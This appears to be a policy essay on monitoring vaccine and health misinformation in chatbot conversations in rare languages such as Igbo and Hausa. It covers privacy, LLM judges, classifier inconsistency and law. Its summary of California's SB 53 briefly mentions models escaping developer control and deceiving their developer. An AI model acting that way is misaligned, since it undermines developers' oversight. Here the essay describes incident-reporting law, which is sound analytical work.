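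Mistakes in identifying languages matter more when a language is rare. If software correctly labelled every Igbo chat but also labelled one in 10,000 other chats as Igbo, about a third of the "Igbo" sample would be in another language. Native speakers would have to check the sample before anyone drew conclusions from it.

Privacy rules can also hide rumours in small languages. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might leak from Clio's output, gives a group of fewer than 50 chats as an example of what Clio would remove. At that threshold, Clio would delete a group of ten Igbo chats about the same rumour, even from the sample of 5,000. The company could collect ten times as many Igbo chats, combine them with chats about the same rumour in other languages, or let a few vetted reviewers see smaller groups. The last option is the easiest for a very small language, but it gives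 up some privacy.

### Ranking claims and choosing languages

Companies already score conversations for harm. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a published method that a company could also apply. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each ChatGPT answer for how likely it was to harm the user's health, how serious the harm could be and how well the answer guarded against it. The model also gave an overall score from 1 to 7, and they counted scores of 3 or below as high-risk. In each country, between 21% and 26% of health conversations were high-risk.

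This estimates the danger of one answer to one person, whereas health agencies' risk levels depend on how many people have heard a claim and what they might do about it. An answer can also be high-risk without being false, because it may fail to refer the user to a professional or play down an urgent problem, as happened in 56 of the 128 high-risk conversations that a researcher examined. A company would therefore need to record falsehood, danger and spread separately.

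The rating also depends on what the judge knows about the user. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella added health details from users' earlier conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Advice to fast, for instance, may be harmless to most adults but dangerous to someone with an ulcer. Judging medical advice properly may therefore require reading more of a person's history, which makes the privacy problem worse. Monitoring rumours can be done with much less personal information, because a claim such as "vaccines cause infertility" is false whoever asks about it.

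A company must also decide which languages to cover. Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap*, argue against choosing by number of users alone. They would give priority to communities that are vulnerable, for example because of conflict, and rely heavily on a service that works badly for them. This would favour Hausa speakers in northern Nigeria over users in a richer market where the software already works. But they don't specify how to weigh vulnerability against quality of service, so two companies could apply the same principle and choose different languages.

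Much of the industry's joint work on languages has so far concerned risks other than health misinformation. In its July 2026 brief on biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum proposes full testing in a set of high-priority languages, basic testing in others and a minimum level of safety for low-resource languages. Weapons deserve priority if risks are ranked by the worst single event they could cause, but the same native speakers and translation checks could also support tests of vaccine claims at a modest extra cost.

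### People who understand the language and the medicine

Automated analysis is designed to keep people from reading private messages. At Microsoft, no researcher saw a raw conversation. This protects users, but it also prevents a Hausa speaker from checking the original and noticing that a summary has mistaken a joke for a question. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio's summaries can misread slang and sarcasm. When they checked 100 randomly chosen conversations by hand, 93% of the summaries were accurate.

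Safety classifiers have similar problems when they apply a written policy in another language. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Pakzad and Nissani tested three classifiers on answers to 30 questions about seeking asylum, each asked in English and Farsi. They wrote the policy in both languages with the same meaning, so its language should not have affected the scores.

One classifier, Glider, changed its score by at least two points on a five-point scale for 36% to 53% of the answers, depending on which model had written them. Glider ran only once, so chance may explain some of the changes. Another classifier, FlowJudge, almost never changed its score that much, but it rated nearly everything highly, so it may have been lenient rather than consistent. The classifiers also rated laws and contact details as correct without being able to look them up. A company that translated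 a vaccine policy into Hausa would be unwise to assume that its classifier applied both versions the same way.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends validating LLM judges separately for each language and combining native fluency with subject expertise. For health claims, this means finding someone like an Igbo-speaking nurse or pharmacist. Companies could hire such people directly or pay local universities and fact-checkers. Mukherjee and Mathew suggest running short projects in which local speakers label a small, carefully chosen set of examples, and using smaller regional models such as AfriBERTa. Either would cost much less than building a large system for each language.

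### Responding and checking the result

Unlike a health ministry, an AI company can change the answer that every user of its chatbot receives. If analysts notice that Hausa speakers are asking how long a vaccine's effect on fertility lasts, the company can ask its model the same question, have a Hausa-speaking clinician assess the answer, and correct the model if the answer wrongly assumes that the vaccine affects fertility. A platform can look for posts that make this claim and attach a fact-check.

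The company can then keep the question as a test for future models. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) used real questions in a similar way. It turned common themes in health questions to Google's Gemini app into question templates, such as whether a certain medicine is safe with a certain condition. These were used to test a model's answers, but not to track rumours.

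However, companies cannot deal with most causes of a rumour, such as clinics that turn people away. Somebody in the health service has to receive the information and act on it. In Ghana, according to Abdulrauf and colleagues, staff collected online discussions of COVID-19 vaccines, and a task force from several sectors checked the false claims, rated their risk and recommended responses every week. Abdulrauf and colleagues propose a permanent unit like this inside each national immunisation programme. A company could send such a unit a weekly count of vaccine questions by topic and language.

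After a correction, the company can easily check whether its model answers properly and whether people are still asking. It should repeat the check with each new model, because newer models are not always safer. In the donated histories, the share of high-risk health conversations rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. It fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, but that result is based on fewer conversations. The rise remained after Roy Chowdhury and Garimella adjusted for the type of question and the country, but people may also have asked harder questions as they came to rely on ChatGPT.

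Mukherjee and Mathew suggest dividing a system's F1 score in a language by its score in English to track whether its performance in that language is catching up. For the claim-matching model that Kazemi and colleagues tested, the ratio for Tamil would be 0.65. Mukherjee and Mathew also suggest comparing how often appeals against removals succeed in each language, although the success rates could look fair even where few speakers know that they can appeal.

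Neither companies nor platforms can see whether a girl was vaccinated. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that they observed questions but not outcomes. Linking chat records to medical records would solve this but would be an unacceptable invasion of privacy. It would be safer to compare totals for each region, such as the numbers of vaccine questions and vaccinations.

### What the law requires

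The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring this kind of monitoring. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these services must assess the serious risks they create, including risks to public health, and consider regional and linguistic differences (Article 34). They must also reduce those risks (Article 35). A platform could respond to a false claim about a vaccine by labeling it or changing what it recommends, because the law does not make such claims illegal or require platforms to delete them.

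Article 40 gives approved researchers access to data that platforms do not publish, and separately lets eligible researchers study public posts. This could provide the figures by language that are missing from company reports. But the research must concern risks in the EU, which should be easier to show for Maltese, an official EU language with roughly half a million speakers, than for Hausa. A researcher studying Hausa posts would have to connect them to a risk within the EU, such as rumours that reach Hausa speakers living there.

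The law also fits chatbots poorly, because legislators wrote it mainly for services that carry or search for other people's content. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine, but an answer that a model composes from its training is harder to classify. Private WhatsApp messages fall outside the rules for platforms.

American laws on AI incidents have a different purpose. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, which are those trained with very large amounts of computing power, to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law covers these four kinds:

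- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- deception by a model against its developer that increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. A company would probably not have to report a measles outbreak that killed more than 50 children, even if false articles from its chatbot contributed to it, because these criteria do not include misinformation.

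New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it too concerns catastrophic harm. Neither law would normally require a company to disclose that its model gives wrong vaccine advice in Igbo.

Drug companies must keep monitoring their products for side effects after regulators approve them, a practice called pharmacovigilance. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that AI health advice has no comparable system. A system that waited for reports from doctors would miss many cases. A doctor who sees a rash can ask which drugs the patient takes, but may never learn that a patient stopped treatment early because of a chatbot's advice. A regulator would therefore have to require AI companies to look for errors themselves.

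### Objections to adoption

The most serious objection is that people ask chatbots things they would tell nobody else. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which examines the privacy of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations, has a separate category for stigmatised conditions such as HIV, mental illness and substance use. If users believed that a company was passing their questions to the government, some would stop asking, probably starting with those who had the most to fear.

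Companies can reduce this risk by sharing only totals. In Anthropic's tests of its own system, about 10% of raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues accept that a description could still reveal something sensitive about a whole community. This is more likely where a language has few speakers. In a foreign city, for example, "Igbo speakers asking about HIV treatment" may describe a small group.

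Much of the work also doesn't require reading users' private conversations. Anyone can ask a chatbot 500 vaccine questions in Igbo and have a nurse mark the answers. Companies need real conversations mainly to learn which questions people are asking. A company could begin with test questions and analyse conversations only during an outbreak or campaign, after telling users and letting them opt out.

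Governments might also use health monitoring to control speech. In 2020, Tanzania stopped publishing COVID-19 figures, and its president declared the country free of the disease. A ministry in that position might have classed accurate warnings as misinformation. Companies can limit the danger by giving governments the number of posts on each topic rather than names or the posts themselves, and by publishing every request for removal. A government could still pass a law demanding more, so in some countries it may be safest not to collect the information at all.

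Even honest health authorities make mistakes. In March 2020, WHO told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, but later accepted that the virus can spread through the air. A system that treated WHO's statement as permanently true would have flagged people who turned out to be right. This is a strong argument against automatically deleting whatever contradicts official advice, but a weaker one against monitoring. Monitors can record the date and strength of the evidence for each verdict, mark disputed claims as unresolved and review them when the advice changes. A health authority should also want to know if many people doubt an official statement, whether or not the statement is correct.

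A leading AI company could afford this monitoring, but a small developer or a health ministry might not be able to. At Clio's 2024 prices, a model could process 5,000 chats for about $2.50, so most of the expense is staff. A native speaker who took two minutes to check each conversation would need about 17 hours to check 500. Checking 500 a week in each of 50 languages would occupy about 21 full-time staff, plus medical experts for the difficult cases. This estimate assumes that qualified people are available, and finding them may be harder than finding the money.

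The last objection is that nobody has shown that monitoring improves health. This is a strong objection to tracking rumours and questions from speakers of neglected languages, but a much weaker one to testing a company's own answers in those languages. If a chatbot tells tuberculosis patients to stop treatment after two months, the company should correct it whether or not a trial has measured the benefit, just as a publisher should correct a wrong dose in a medical textbook.

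### Who should run the monitoring

A company, an independent group or a health ministry could run the monitoring, and each would have access to different information.

| | Company | Independent group | Health ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private conversations | Those it keeps and can read | Only those that users donate | None, unless a company shares totals |
| Other sources | Public posts, if it runs a platform | Public posts, tiplines, test questions | Hotlines, clinics, community meetings |
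| Likely speed | Days | Weeks to months | Days to weeks |
| Direct control over a chatbot's answers | Yes | No | No |
| Main conflict of interest | Hiding its own product's errors | Pleasing its funders | Hiding its own failures |

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have shown that monitoring is possible without a company's permission. They paid 1,252 people to export their ChatGPT histories and upload them. Before the upload, software on each person's device removed details such as names and email addresses. They collected 15,555 health conversations this way.

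Their method has limits as a warning system. The participants were online workers, many of them young. The main results are by country, so they do not show whether answers were worse in Hausa than in English. The researchers finished collecting histories in February 2026 and published in October, but WHO and UNICEF want data no more than two weeks old in an emergency. A permanent panel of donors could work faster and recruit several hundred speakers of each neglected language.

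If companies did the monitoring, they would have the most data and could make corrections fastest, but outsiders would have to trust what they chose to publish. Past reports give little reason for confidence, since Anthropic combined seven languages into one safety score for Claude Fable 5.1 and platforms filled in the EU's new transparency template in incompatible ways. A ministry would know the most about local clinics and rumours, but it would have a reason to play down a vaccine shortage its own officials had caused.

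Dividing the work could limit these conflicts. Companies would analyse conversations on their own systems and release weekly totals by topic and language. An independent body funded by several sources would choose the languages, test the systems with its own questions and audit the companies' figures. Ministries would receive the totals, add what they heard from clinics and hotlines, and decide how to respond, but would have no access to the conversations.

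The audit matters most when a company reports that it found no false claims in a language such as Igbo. The independent body could secretly submit a few false claims in Igbo from test accounts and see whether they appeared in the company's results. If they did not, the company's report would be very weak evidence that there were none.
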